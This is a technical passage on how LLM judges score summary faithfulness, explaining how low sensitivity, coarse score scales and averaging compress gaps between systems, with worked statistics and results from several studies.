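GPT-5.4 comes first or ties for first in every column, and it had the smallest gap in the human evaluation. The rest of the order is much less certain. Kimi is second without the models' marks for themselves, fourth with them, and last on the claim scores. Claude moves from fourth to second when its own marks count.

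Both ways of combining the marks can bias the comparison. Leaving out a model's own marks gives each model a different panel of four judges, which favors models whose own marks are generally strict. Including them allows self-preference to affect the scores. Including Claude's own marks, one set in five, reduced its gap by 0.23 points, so they must have been more than a point more favorable to its summaries than the other judges' marks.

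The five models' claim scores differ by at most 0.019, less than a third of the human lead on four of the datasets. GPT-5.4 did the checking for all four methods, although it was also one of the models being evaluated. The significance tests compare each model with the human-written summaries, not with the other models.

On individual texts, the judges could somewhat tell the models' summaries apart. Six summaries form 15 pairs, and the judges agreed with the human majority about which summary in a pair was more faithful 73.4% to 82.5% of the time. Only five of the 15 pairs include the human-written summary. Even if the judges agreed with the raters on all five, they must also have agreed on at least 60% to 74% of the ten pairs that compare two models, while guessing would give about 50%. The models' averages can still be close, because the model that writes the more faithful summary may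 vary from text to text.

### Changing the material without changing the judge

The multilingual study by Mehrabi and colleagues showed that the choice of texts can push scores toward the top of the scale even when the judge is able to give low marks.

Its evidence about summaries is weaker. The researchers reported the ceiling for question answering and for translations with human references, where averages exceeded 4.5. When they compared human-written references with real system outputs, they pooled summaries with translations. The system outputs also came from a separate benchmark for African languages, so the two sets differed in source texts and language mix as well as in who or what wrote them.

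For the human-written summaries alone, the choice of judge accounted for about 44% of the variation in scores. One judge, Gemma 3 27B, gave them an average of only 3.15 out of 5 with the plainest prompt. Good summaries don't guarantee high scores from every judge, and high scores can reflect the judge as well as the summaries.

Easy source texts probably don't explain the ceiling in the ServiceNow study. Its models summarized scientific papers, government reports and patents, and Vectara's detector finds more hallucinations in summaries of similarly long, technical texts. Yet no model in the ServiceNow study averaged below 9.97 out of 10.

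Claude-3.7-Sonnet, one of the models that summarized the 445 contracts, allows a rough comparison. Vectara's detector flagged 4.4% of its summaries of short news texts on the old leaderboard. At that rate, about 20 of its contract summaries would contain a hallucination. But its average hallucination score on the contracts rounded to 1.00, so GPT-4.1 could have deducted little more than two points in total. Contracts may be easier to summarize accurately than they look, and some of the detector's flags may be false alarms. If these possibilities don't explain the difference, GPT-4.1 missed most of the errors.

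## How errors the judge misses shrink the gap between systems

If about 20 of Claude-3.7-Sonnet's contract summaries contained a hallucination, and GPT-4.1 deducted a full point for each one it detected, then it detected at most one in nine. A judge that misses this many hallucinations gives high average scores both to systems that hallucinate rarely and to systems that hallucinate often. Two error rates, long used in medical testing, determine how much of the difference between systems shows up in their scores.

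### Sensitivity and specificity

A judge can pass an unfaithful summary or flag a faithful one. Direct scores turn into verdicts of this kind once someone sets a cutoff, for example by treating every mark below the maximum as a flag. Suppose people check 1,000 summaries by one system, overlook nothing, and find 100 that are unfaithful. The judge's verdicts on the same summaries might look like this:

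| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful summaries | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Faithful summaries | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 48 | 952 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of unfaithful summaries that the judge flags, here 30 of 100, or 0.30. Specificity is the share of faithful summaries that it passes, here 882 of 900, or 0.98. Papers on judges often swap the two terms because they treat a correct answer as the positive result.

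Overall agreement is much less informative. This judge agrees with the people on 912 of the 1,000 summaries, but a judge that passed everything would agree on 900. *Averaging Bias* (2026) reports that one judge, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of summary sentences, depending on the benchmark. That figure alone doesn't show how many of the errors the judge caught.

Let p be the true share of a system's summaries that are unfaithful, and let q be the share that the judge flags. Write Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. Correct flags make up Se × p of all summaries. False alarms make up (1 − Sp) × (1 − p), because the judge wrongly flags a share 1 − Sp of the faithful ones. Together:

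q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives the form found in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026):

q = (Se + Sp − 1) × p + (1 − Sp)

The last term is the same for every system, provided that the judge is equally good at checking all of them. It therefore cancels out when one system's flagged rate is subtracted from another's:

q_B − q_A = (Se + Sp − 1) × (p_B − p_A)

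Statisticians call the factor Se + Sp − 1 Youden's index, or J. It equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags faithful and unfaithful summaries at the same rate. When J is 0, the scores don't reflect even a large difference between systems.

When scores are near the ceiling, J nearly equals sensitivity. A judge that flags fewer than 0.5% of summaries can't wrongly flag much more than 0.5% of the faithful ones, so its specificity must be close to 1. If such a judge catches one error in ten, it shrinks every gap between systems to about a tenth of its true size.

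### Eight points become two

Suppose that 2% of system A's summaries and 10% of system B's are unfaithful. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.98, as in the table above, so J is 0.28.

| | System A | System B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unfaithful | 2.00% | 10.00% | 8.00 |
| Unfaithful and flagged | 0.60% | 3.00% | 2.40 |
| Faithful but flagged | 1.96% | 1.80% | −0.16 |
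| All flagged | 2.56% | 4.80% | 2.24 |

B produces five times as many unfaithful summaries as A, but the judge flags B's summaries less than twice as often as A's. If a flagged summary scores 0 and any other scores 1, A averages 0.974 and B averages 0.952.

False alarms also account for more than three quarters of A's flags. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem in estimates of how much online content breaks a platform's rules, where the false alarm rate dominates the result when violations are rare. The judge therefore makes A look worse than it is and B look better. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the error rate at which the bias changes direction. For this judge it is about 2.8%, and the judge pulls every system's apparent error rate toward that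 value.

A smaller gap takes more summaries to detect. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) while accepting a 5% risk of a false positive when there is none. For two systems with separate sets of summaries, the number needed from each is approximately

n = 7.85 × [q_A × (1 − q_A) + q_B × (1 − q_B)] / (q_B − q_A)²

where 7.85 is the constant that goes with those two percentages. For a perfect judge, the flagged rates are the true rates, 2% and 10%, and n is about 135. For the judge in the example, n is about 1,100. The gap is 3.6 times smaller, which alone would multiply n by almost 13, but flagged rates of 2.6% and 4.8% also vary less from sample to sample than rates of 2% and 10%.

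### When a test finds no significant difference

A team that doesn't know its judge's sensitivity might collect 135 summaries from each system and run a significance test. With this judge, the test detects the fivefold difference between the systems' error rates only about one time in six.

A confidence interval is more informative than the verdict. If the flagged rates match their expected values of 2.6% and 4.8%, the 95% interval for the gap between them runs from −2.2 to 6.7 points. Dividing by J gives an interval for the true gap of −8 to 24 points. The data are therefore compatible with no difference between the systems, with A's rate of unfaithful summaries being up to 8 points higher than B's, and with B's being up to 24 points higher than A's.

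To claim that two systems are equally accurate, the team has to decide beforehand which difference is too small to matter, then show that the whole interval for the difference lies within that limit. Suppose both systems have a true error rate of 5% and the team wants an interval of plus or minus two percentage points. With a perfect judge, the team needs about 900 summaries from each system. With the judge in the example, it needs about 8,000, even if it knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly.

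Giving both systems the same documents helps somewhat. Neither system can get an easier set by luck, and documents on which both make errors no longer add noise to the difference between them. If B makes an error on every document where A does, a comparison with a perfect judge needs about 90 documents instead of 135.

Pairing helps much less when the judge misses most errors. If both summaries of a difficult document are unfaithful, a judge that catches 30% of errors independently will catch both only 9% of the time, so pairing reduces the number of documents needed only from about 1,100 to 1,060. The saving is larger if the judge's mistakes depend on the document, for instance because a confusing table of dates causes false alarms for both systems. In the most favorable case, where the judge flags B on every document on which it flags A, about 340 documents are enough. *Bias and Uncertainty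 in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends keeping such pairs together when computing confidence intervals. Pairing reduces the noise, but the measured gap between the systems is still 2.2 points instead of eight.

### How many errors judges miss

Early evidence came from tests with inserted errors. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) took answers that GPT-4-Turbo had written to 500 prompts and made 1,884 changes that should have lowered their scores. Of these, 483 were factual errors, such as turning 1987 into 1887. Five judges common at the time missed the drop in quality in more than half of cases on average. Sometimes a judge described the error in its explanation but left the score unchanged, which matters for direct scoring because only the score is averaged.

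Those judges are now several generations old, and their task was harder in one respect, because they had to rely on their own knowledge when scoring a single answer, while a judge of summaries has the source text. Judges in the same tests did better when they also had a correct answer for comparison.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured both error rates on mistakes that models had made on their own. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same 14 then judged all the feedback. Human experts sorted nearly 6,000 comments from six of the models into valid and invalid, and found about 7.5% invalid. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones, a pattern Jain and colleagues call agreeableness bias.

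Adding more judges didn't help much, because they tended to miss the same errors. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid comments. Rejecting a comment when at least four judges objected caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid comments.

Gemini 2.5-Pro was an exception. It caught 53.5% of the invalid comments but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones, so its J is 0.37. With those rates, it would show a gap of 3.0 points between systems A and B, compared with 2.2 for the judge in the example. But it would also flag 17% of A's summaries and 20% of B's, and most of the flagged summaries would be faithful. These false flags add so much noise that, despite the wider gap, a test would need about 2,650 summaries from each system instead of 1,100 to tell which system is better.

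A judge of feedback on student code has to work out what a program does, what the student intended and whether the advice would help, while a judge of summaries only compares two texts. Jain and colleagues think that judges probably miss errors in other fields too, but they tested only feedback on code. Their figures make low sensitivity plausible for summaries but don't establish it.

### Measurements from 2026

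*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on 192 summaries that Llama-3.3-70B wrote of conversations between people and an AI assistant. Annotators found at least one hallucination in 70.3% of the summaries. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then looked for hallucinations sentence by sentence, with several definitions of hallucination tried in the prompt. Depending on the definition, balanced accuracy was 63% to 67% for GPT-5 and 65% to 68% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1.

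The judges did worst on words that change the meaning, such as "tofu" where the conversation has "mushroom". On these errors, GPT-5's balanced accuracy was 55% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 52%, while guessing gives 50%. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the models tolerate changes in meaning that the study's fairly strict annotators did not. Balanced accuracy doesn't distinguish missed errors from false alarms. Both reduce the gap between systems, but only missed errors push the scores toward the ceiling.

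Judges got better results on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of statements that people have checked against source documents. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, ran three judges on it, with prices that differed at least tenfold. With the source, their balanced accuracy was 0.775 to 0.795. Without it, even the best judge reached only 0.587. These results translate into the following values of J:

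| Judge | Material | J | An 8-point gap becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical judge among the 14 | Feedback on student programs | about 0.2 | about 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | Summaries of conversations | 0.26 to 0.34 | 2.1 to 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Summaries of conversations | 0.30 to 0.37 | 2.4 to 2.9 |
| Three judges without the source | Statements in LLM-AggreFact | 0.13 to 0.17 | 1.0 to 1.4 |
| The same three with the source | Statements in LLM-AggreFact | 0.55 to 0.59 | 4.4 to 4.7 |

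Even the best of these judges would hide about 40% of the gap.

Judges miss some errors because they check whether the main point survived. *FACTWASH* (2026) examines language models that turn hearsay into fact when they condense what they read into short stored "memories". For example, a model might store that a bridge's repair costs were up 12% when the article only attributes that claim to Mayor Ruiz. Researchers asked a judge whether each memory would mislead a later reader. In real output, the judge missed 14 of the 20 memories that a human labeller considered misleading, and it rarely raised a false alarm. When it passed a memory, it explained that the memory captured the "core fact". Replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Sonnet 5 reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

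The sensitivity of 0.30 in the worked example is therefore realistic for at least one kind of subtle error. With only 20 cases, though, the true figure could be from about 0.12 to 0.54. The same judge did much better on phrasings the researchers had deliberately made tricky, which fits the suspicion that planted errors are easier to notice.

Judges can also reject correct answers. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) compared the verdicts of seven judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, with human labels of whether each of 900 answers to general questions was true. When the prompt told the judges to reject anything that the short reference answer didn't support, they tended to reject correct answers that contained additional true details. For most combinations of judge and answering model, asking about truth instead reduced these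 false alarms, and the verdicts agreed better with the human labels. Sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on the prompt and the definition of an error as well as the model, so a team can't reuse values from a study that used a different prompt.

### Newer systems make errors that are harder to catch

The formula for the gap assumes that the judge is equally sensitive to every system's errors. *UniSumEval*, a collection of human-checked summaries, casts doubt on that assumption. To build it, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) had nine systems summarize 225 texts, including news, medical papers, government reports and meetings. A judge, Claude 2.1, checked every sentence of the summaries for factual errors. Three human annotators then checked the same 8,133 sentences and could overrule the judge.

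Lee, Yun and colleagues report how often annotators rejected one of the judge's flags and how often they found an error in a sentence that it had passed. Simple subtraction gives the number of errors the judge caught and the number it missed:

| Systems | Errors according to annotators | Caught by the judge | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older systems (BART, Flan-T5) | 836 | 774 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
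| Open language models | 983 | 696 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Proprietary language models | 422 | 193 | 0.46 | 0.99 |

These numbers count each annotator's verdict separately, so an error that all three annotators noticed is counted three times. Lee, Yun and colleagues attribute the pattern to newer models making more complex errors, which often involve subtle misrepresentations.

Several features of the study could distort these figures. Annotators saw the judge's verdict and its reason before they decided, which probably made them agree with it more often and so raised all three sensitivities. The researchers also chose the texts partly because the judge had flagged at least one summary of each, so the errors it could catch are overrepresented. The judge, Claude 2.1, was also one of the three proprietary systems and may have flagged fewer of the errors in its own summaries.

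Annotator mistakes could also make the judge's sensitivity appear to fall, because they make up a larger share of recorded errors where real errors are rare. Annotators found errors in 1.8% of the sentences that the judge had passed for older systems, and in 2.7% and 2.8% for the other two groups. Some of these may be mistakes. In the extreme case, if all of the judge's apparent misses for older systems were annotator mistakes, and annotators made them at the same rate for all three groups, sensitivity would still decline, but less, from 1.00 for older systems to 0.88 and 0.70 for the other two.

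Two equally faulty systems can get different scores if the judge is less sensitive to one system's errors. Suppose 10% of each system's summaries are unfaithful and the judge's specificity is 0.98. If the judge catches 93% of the old system's errors and 46% of the new one's, it flags 11.1% of the old system's summaries and 6.4% of the new one's. The new system appears much more faithful only because its errors are harder for the judge to detect.

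The ranking can even reverse. The judge would flag 7.5% of summaries from an old system that is unfaithful in 6% of them, compared with 6.4% for the new system, although the old system makes fewer errors. If the judge raises no false alarms, it ranks two systems correctly only when the better one has the lower product of error rate and sensitivity.

Unequal sensitivity can also widen a gap. In *UniSumEval*, annotators found errors in 8.4% of the sentences by open models and 5.1% of those by proprietary ones, a gap of 3.4 points before rounding. The judge flagged 7.5% and 3.0%, a gap of 4.5 points. It ranked the two groups correctly but overstated the proprietary models' lead because it missed a larger share of their errors.

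The same mechanism can produce a ceiling over time. If each generation of models makes fewer errors and the judge misses a larger share of them, scores rise faster than faithfulness. Developers speed this up when they use a judge to filter training data or choose between versions of a model, because the remaining errors are disproportionately ones that judge misses.

### Correcting the scores

Anyone who knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can solve the flagged-rate equation for the true rate:

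p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. For system B in the example, it gives (0.048 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.28 = 0.10, the correct rate.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two comments on a scientific paper made a similar point. On 164 pairs with human labels, GPT-5.4 recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, which gives a J of 0.84. The researchers then used these rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs.

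The correction needs human labels because we can't work out the judge's accuracy from flagged rates alone. A flagged rate of 2.56% is consistent with system A's true error rate of 2%. With a judge that raises no false alarms, the same flagged rate would mean a true error rate of 2.8% if the judge catches 90% of errors, or 25.6% if it catches 10%.

Near the ceiling, measuring the judge's sensitivity takes many human labels because unfaithful summaries are rare. If only 5% of a system's output is unfaithful, people have to check about 1,000 summaries to find 50. If the judge catches 15 of the 50, its sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.44. For system B, that uncertainty alone puts the corrected error rate anywhere between 7% and 16%. The estimate of specificity has to be even more precise. If the true specificity is 0.98 but the team estimates it at 0.975, system A's corrected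 error rate is 0.2%, while an estimate of 0.985 makes it 3.7%.

If the flagged rate is lower than the false alarm rate, the formula returns a negative number, which the reviewers study replaces with zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports an extreme case involving AI agents that carry out transactions for customers. The judge caught only about a fifth of the known types of problem, and in one batch it flagged nothing. The paper concludes that a flagged rate near zero is uninformative about the true rate, which is slightly too strong. If a team knew that its judge caught 20% of errors, zero flags among 445 summaries would make a true error rate above about 3.4% unlikely. The team couldn't set such a limit without a trustworthy figure for the judge's sensitivity.

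The correction also magnifies noise, because dividing by 0.28 multiplies the random error in each flagged rate by 3.6. Uncertainty about sensitivity and specificity adds more. If both systems share the same correction, it restores the gap from 2.2 points to eight but enlarges the noise by the same factor, so a difference that wasn't statistically significant before the correction doesn't become significant.

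It may therefore be better to use human labels directly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues derived the condition under which a corrected judge with unlimited summaries gives a lower-variance estimate than human labels alone, when both methods use the same number of human labels. To meet it, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 0.96 on both if 5% of summaries are unfaithful, and about 0.98 if 2% are. At the 5% rate, the corrected estimate from the judge in the example would have nearly eight times the variance of the estimate from human labels alone. None of the seven judges that Lee, Zeng and colleagues measured on chatbot comparisons met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

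Differences in the judge's sensitivity between systems are a more serious problem, because more data can't fix them. Suppose someone had measured how often Claude 2.1 misjudged sentences from the older systems in *UniSumEval*, then used those rates to correct its results for the proprietary models. The corrected share of sentences with errors would be −2.0%, while annotators found errors in 5.1%. Using the rates for open models instead gives 2.0%, which is further from the annotators' figure than the uncorrected 3.0%.

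Fiedler found a worse case with biology questions. Gemma 3's accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's, but two judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma. Their raw verdicts put Gemma 12 to 13 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models made the error larger, putting Gemma 22 to 33 points behind with confidence intervals that excluded zero.

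Error rates estimated on some systems can be applied to another when the judge makes mistakes at similar rates on all of them. Jain and colleagues used human labels for five models to estimate their judges' error rates, then predicted the share of valid comments by a sixth. Their largest error averaged 1.2 percentage points, compared with 15.8 points when they used no human labels. A team can't know in advance whether its judge's error rates will be similar across systems, so it needs some human labels for each system it compares.

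Once a team has those labels, it can use PPI++, which estimates each system's accuracy from the human verdicts on a sample of its output. PPI++ then adjusts that estimate by the difference between the judge's average on all the output and its average on the sample. The worse the judge is, the less weight this adjustment gets, so with a very poor judge the result is close to the estimate from human labels alone. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points, about three times the true difference.

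## What a single score loses: coarse scales and averaging

A judge can detect an error and still not lower the score, as Doddapaneni and colleagues found.

Detecting an error and producing a rating seem to happen at different points inside a model. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) tested Themis and Prometheus, two small models trained as judges, on summaries into which GPT-4o had inserted errors such as swapped names. Both models have 32 layers. The first few responded to the altered word, the middle layers carried that signal to the end of the prompt, and a rating became readable only around layer 25 or 26. Ratings also varied with the type of error, and Themis typically gave a 2 out of 5 for a swapped name and a 4 for a wrong verb tense.

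An error's effect could be lost before it reaches the final score. Vasava and Jiang can't tell how often this happens, because they kept only the summaries whose rating changed after an error was added.

Even if the signal survives, the judge has to express its assessment as one number and an evaluator then averages many such numbers, and both steps can hide errors.

### Ties on a coarse scale

A judge that reports only its most likely score can give two summaries the same 5 even if it is much less sure about one of them. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that whole-number scores can lose information in this way, and that a score based on the judge's whole distribution over scores can distinguish such a pair. G-Eval's expected score is one example.

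Different probability distributions can also have the same expected score. A judge that puts all its probability on 4 and a judge that splits it evenly between 3 and 5 both produce 4.0, although only the second assigns any probability to a score that indicates a serious error.

Ties become more common when a judge uses only part of the scale. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) works out the consequence for a judge that squeezes true quality from 1 to 10 into a narrower band. If the squeezing is even, two texts are certain to get different scores only when their true quality differs by at least

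step × 9 / width of the band

where the step is the smallest difference between two possible scores. A judge that scores in steps of 0.1 but stays between 8 and 10 needs a true difference of 0.45. With whole numbers, it needs 4.5, half of the full range. This is an argument about an idealized judge, but it shows why a nominal ten-point scale may offer only three usable scores.

A finer scale seems the obvious remedy. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, provide a way to test it. They took 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and had 12 judges score every answer separately, once from 1 to 5 and once from 1 to 10. They then counted how often the preferred answer got the higher score, and how often it got at least an equal one. Subtraction gives the ties and the reversed pairs:

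| Judge | Scale | Preferred answer higher | Tie | Preferred answer lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B | 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |
| Average of all 12 | 1 to 5 | 33.8% | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Average of all 12 | 1 to 10 | 43.2% | 35.6% | 21.2% |

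The ten-point scale removed a third of the ties, but it put many of the newly separated pairs in the wrong order. For InternLM2.5, the numbers of correct and reversed pairs rose by almost the same amount, as they would if the ties had been broken at random. If all remaining ties were broken at random, the average judge would agree with the recorded preferences 60.4% of the time on the five-point scale and 61.0% on the ten-point scale. Llama 70B gained more, from about 71% to 75%, so a finer scale helps when the judge can make finer distinctions than five points allow.

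These were general chatbot answers, and the judges had no source text to check them against. GPT-4's preferences were also the standard, so a reversed pair disagrees with GPT-4 but isn't necessarily wrong. Still, fewer ties don't guarantee a better ranking.

LLM judges may not use a finer scale as intended. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that judges of summaries did not keep to the scale they were given when researchers made it finer.

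### Favorite numbers

Changing the scale can remove a ceiling from the reported scores without revealing anything about the texts. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the answers, criteria and judge the same and changed only the numbers the judge could use. They tried 13 formats in their main test and converted all the scores to a range of 0 to 100. When GPT-5-mini judged its own answers on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, its average was 97.4 with a scale of 0 to 5 but 93.3 with a scale of 0 to 10.

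Some unusual ranges had much larger effects because GPT-5-mini kept choosing familiar numbers:

| Range offered | Most frequent score | Share of all scores | Same score on 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 5.0 | 78.9% | 100 |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90 |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80 |

With the last range, the judge often gave 7.0 although 7.2 was available. Someone who saw only the converted scores might think the judge had found more faults. 81.5% of the scores differed by more than ten points from those given on a plain 0-to-100 scale.

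Kim and colleagues reduced the problem with a clearer prompt, which told the judge to give the stated maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer. On a mathematics benchmark, the share of scores that differed by more than ten points from those on the 0-to-5 scale fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, where quality is more a matter of opinion, it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%.

Stronger judges generally gave more stable scores. Switching from a 0–5 scale to the unusual range 0.74–1.48 moved 12.7% of GPT-5.4's scores by more than ten points, compared with 99.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. But a judge whose scores shift can still rank answers fairly well. Although 88% of Gemma-3-4B's scores moved by more than ten points, it scored a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one about 87.5% of the time, counting ties as half.

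Fujinuma found similar biases in small judges that rated the coherence of summaries. On a scale of 2 to 6, two Llama models favored 4, while two Qwen models favored 2, the worst score. On a scale of 0 to 4, the same Qwen models still leaned towards 2, now the middle score. Fujinuma reduced the effect by subtracting part of a smaller related model's preference for each digit from the judge's own, since models from one family tend to favor the same digits. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge, this raised the average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.392 to 0.438.

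If an LLM judge tends to repeat one score, and that score is at the top of the scale, the results look like a ceiling effect. On another scale, the same tendency can produce low or middling scores. In either case, the scores don't show how many errors the texts contain.

### Getting finer scores out of the same judge

Running a judge several times and averaging its scores can recover some of the detail that a single whole-number score loses. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* ran each of its judges 64 times per mathematical solution. Two Qwen judges gave scores that clustered near 10, while two GPT-OSS judges used much of the scale. The Qwen judges still ranked the solutions nearly as well. The chance that a correct solution outscored a wrong one, counting ties as half, was 69.5% and 65.8% for the Qwen judges and 71.4% and 69.0% for the GPT-OSS judges. The Qwen judge with the most clustered scores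 (69.5%) did slightly better than the smaller GPT-OSS judge (69.0%).

Averaging can reveal small differences between solutions. Over 64 runs, a solution with sixty 10s and four 9s averages 9.94, while one with only 10s averages 10. A team that runs the judge once can't see that difference, and repetition can't help if the judge gives a 10 every time. The researchers also had the GPT-OSS judges use a yes-or-no prompt. Over 64 runs, its ranking had a correlation of about 0.94 to 0.95 with the ranking from the ten-point scale, so even a two-point scale lost little with enough repetition.

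Reading the probabilities directly is cheaper than running a judge 64 times. Girrbach and colleagues compared three ways of doing without the printed score:

- an expected score, as in G-Eval
- the probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked whether a response is good
- a probe, which is a simple statistical model that predicts quality from the judge's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing the text)

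On tests with pairs of answers, the first two methods usually did at least as well as the ten-point scale, with average accuracy up to five percentage points higher. They failed for Prometheus, which didn't follow the new prompts, but a probe could still extract a useful signal from its activations.

The probability of "yes" was competitive at picking the better answer of a pair, although most of its values were close to 0 or 1. A measure can therefore rank answers usefully even when most of its values are near the ends of the scale, provided that nobody rounds them. However, the probability of "yes" had a clearly lower correlation with graded ratings than the expected score did.

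Haldar and colleagues tested whether judges' internal states contain more information about faithfulness than their scores do. Versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 with about 27 billion parameters each rated the SummEval summaries. The researchers recorded each model's activations just before it gave its score and broke them down into separate features. They trained probes on the few dozen features that best tracked the experts' ratings, using 1,280 summaries, and tested the probes on another 320.

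A probe learns from expert ratings, which gives it an unfair advantage over a judge that has never seen any. As a control, Haldar and colleagues trained another probe on the same ratings but let it see only the judge's probabilities for the five possible scores. The table shows agreement with the experts on consistency, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce:

| Source of the rating | Qwen 3.5 | Gemma 3 |
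|---|---|---|
| The judge's reported score | 0.532 | 0.639 |
| Probe on the five score probabilities | 0.565 | 0.537 |
| Probe on internal features | 0.694 | 0.557 |

For Qwen 3.5, learning from the experts' ratings explains only a small part of the gain. The internal features added another 0.129, so the model's activations contained information about faithfulness that was missing from its scores. The probe came close to 0.749, the average agreement between one expert and the other two.

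For Gemma 3, the probe did worse than the reported score, so this method does not always recover hidden information. This may be partly because the probe had few bad summaries to learn from. Of the 1,280 training summaries, experts had rated only 125 below 4 out of 5 for consistency. This skew in SummEval makes it hard both to evaluate judges and to train a better one.

The result for Qwen doesn't prove that the judge uses these features when it forms a score. The systems in SummEval are also old and make more obvious errors than current models, so subtler errors may produce a weaker signal in the activations. Probes require access to those activations, so they can't be used on judges that a company offers only through an interface.

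### One false sentence in twenty

Averaging can produce near-perfect scores even when the judge finds every error. The Mill Bridge summary has three sentences, and only the last one, about the lorries, contains a mistake. If a supported sentence counts as 1 and an unsupported one as 0, the mean is 2/3. The strict rule takes the minimum instead of the mean, so the summary gets 0.

If the same mistake appears in a summary of twenty sentences, the mean rises to 0.95, while the strict score remains 0. A lorry driver who relies on the summary will still end up at a closed bridge. A system can therefore raise its mean by adding true sentences, without correcting any mistakes.

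Averaging over documents hides even more. In this example, all summaries have twenty sentences and the judge is perfect:

| System | Unfaithful summaries | False sentences in each of them | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1 | 0.999 |
| B | 10% | 1 | 0.995 |
| C | 2% | 10 | 0.990 |

A and B differ by eight percentage points under the strict rule but by only 0.004 in the mean. If the judge caught 30% of the false sentences and raised no false alarms, the means would be 0.9997 and 0.9985, which both round to 1.00 at two decimal places.

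The gap between A and B looks small partly because the means are rounded. Each of their unfaithful summaries loses exactly 0.05, so their means contain the same information as their strict error rates, and reporting more decimals would recover it. More decimals wouldn't fix the comparison between B and C, because C has the lowest mean even though it produces unfaithful summaries only a fifth as often as B.

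Likewise, a mean of 0.995 could come from B, or from a system that entirely fabricates one summary in 200 and makes no other errors. Publishing the share of summaries with at least one error, along with the mean, would distinguish these systems.

Deciding whether a summary can go out unchecked requires the strict result, while estimating how much of the text is wrong requires the mean.

The strict rule is more vulnerable to the judge's own mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of supported sentences, a faithful summary of twenty sentences gets a mean score of 0.98 on average but passes the strict rule only 67% of the time, assuming the mistakes are independent. Some of a system's distance from the ceiling under the strict rule may therefore come from wrong rejections.

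### Human labels that forgive single errors

Researchers usually check judges against human verdicts on whole summaries, assuming that people apply the strict rule. *Averaging Bias* tests that assumption on four benchmarks in which each summary has one human label, faithful or not. Five open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters judged the summaries sentence by sentence. *Averaging Bias* combines these verdicts once by the strict rule and once by the mean, then measures which result correlates better with the human labels.

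| Benchmark | Summaries | Strict rule, Qwen3-32B | Mean, Qwen3-32B | Judges for which the mean fit better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 |

The clearest evidence comes from HaluEval, which is large enough that the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. The pattern is weak on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm. The researchers point out that a small gap doesn't prove the labels are strict. In their simulation of DiverSumm, the two correlations were equal when 40% of the labels followed an averaging rule.

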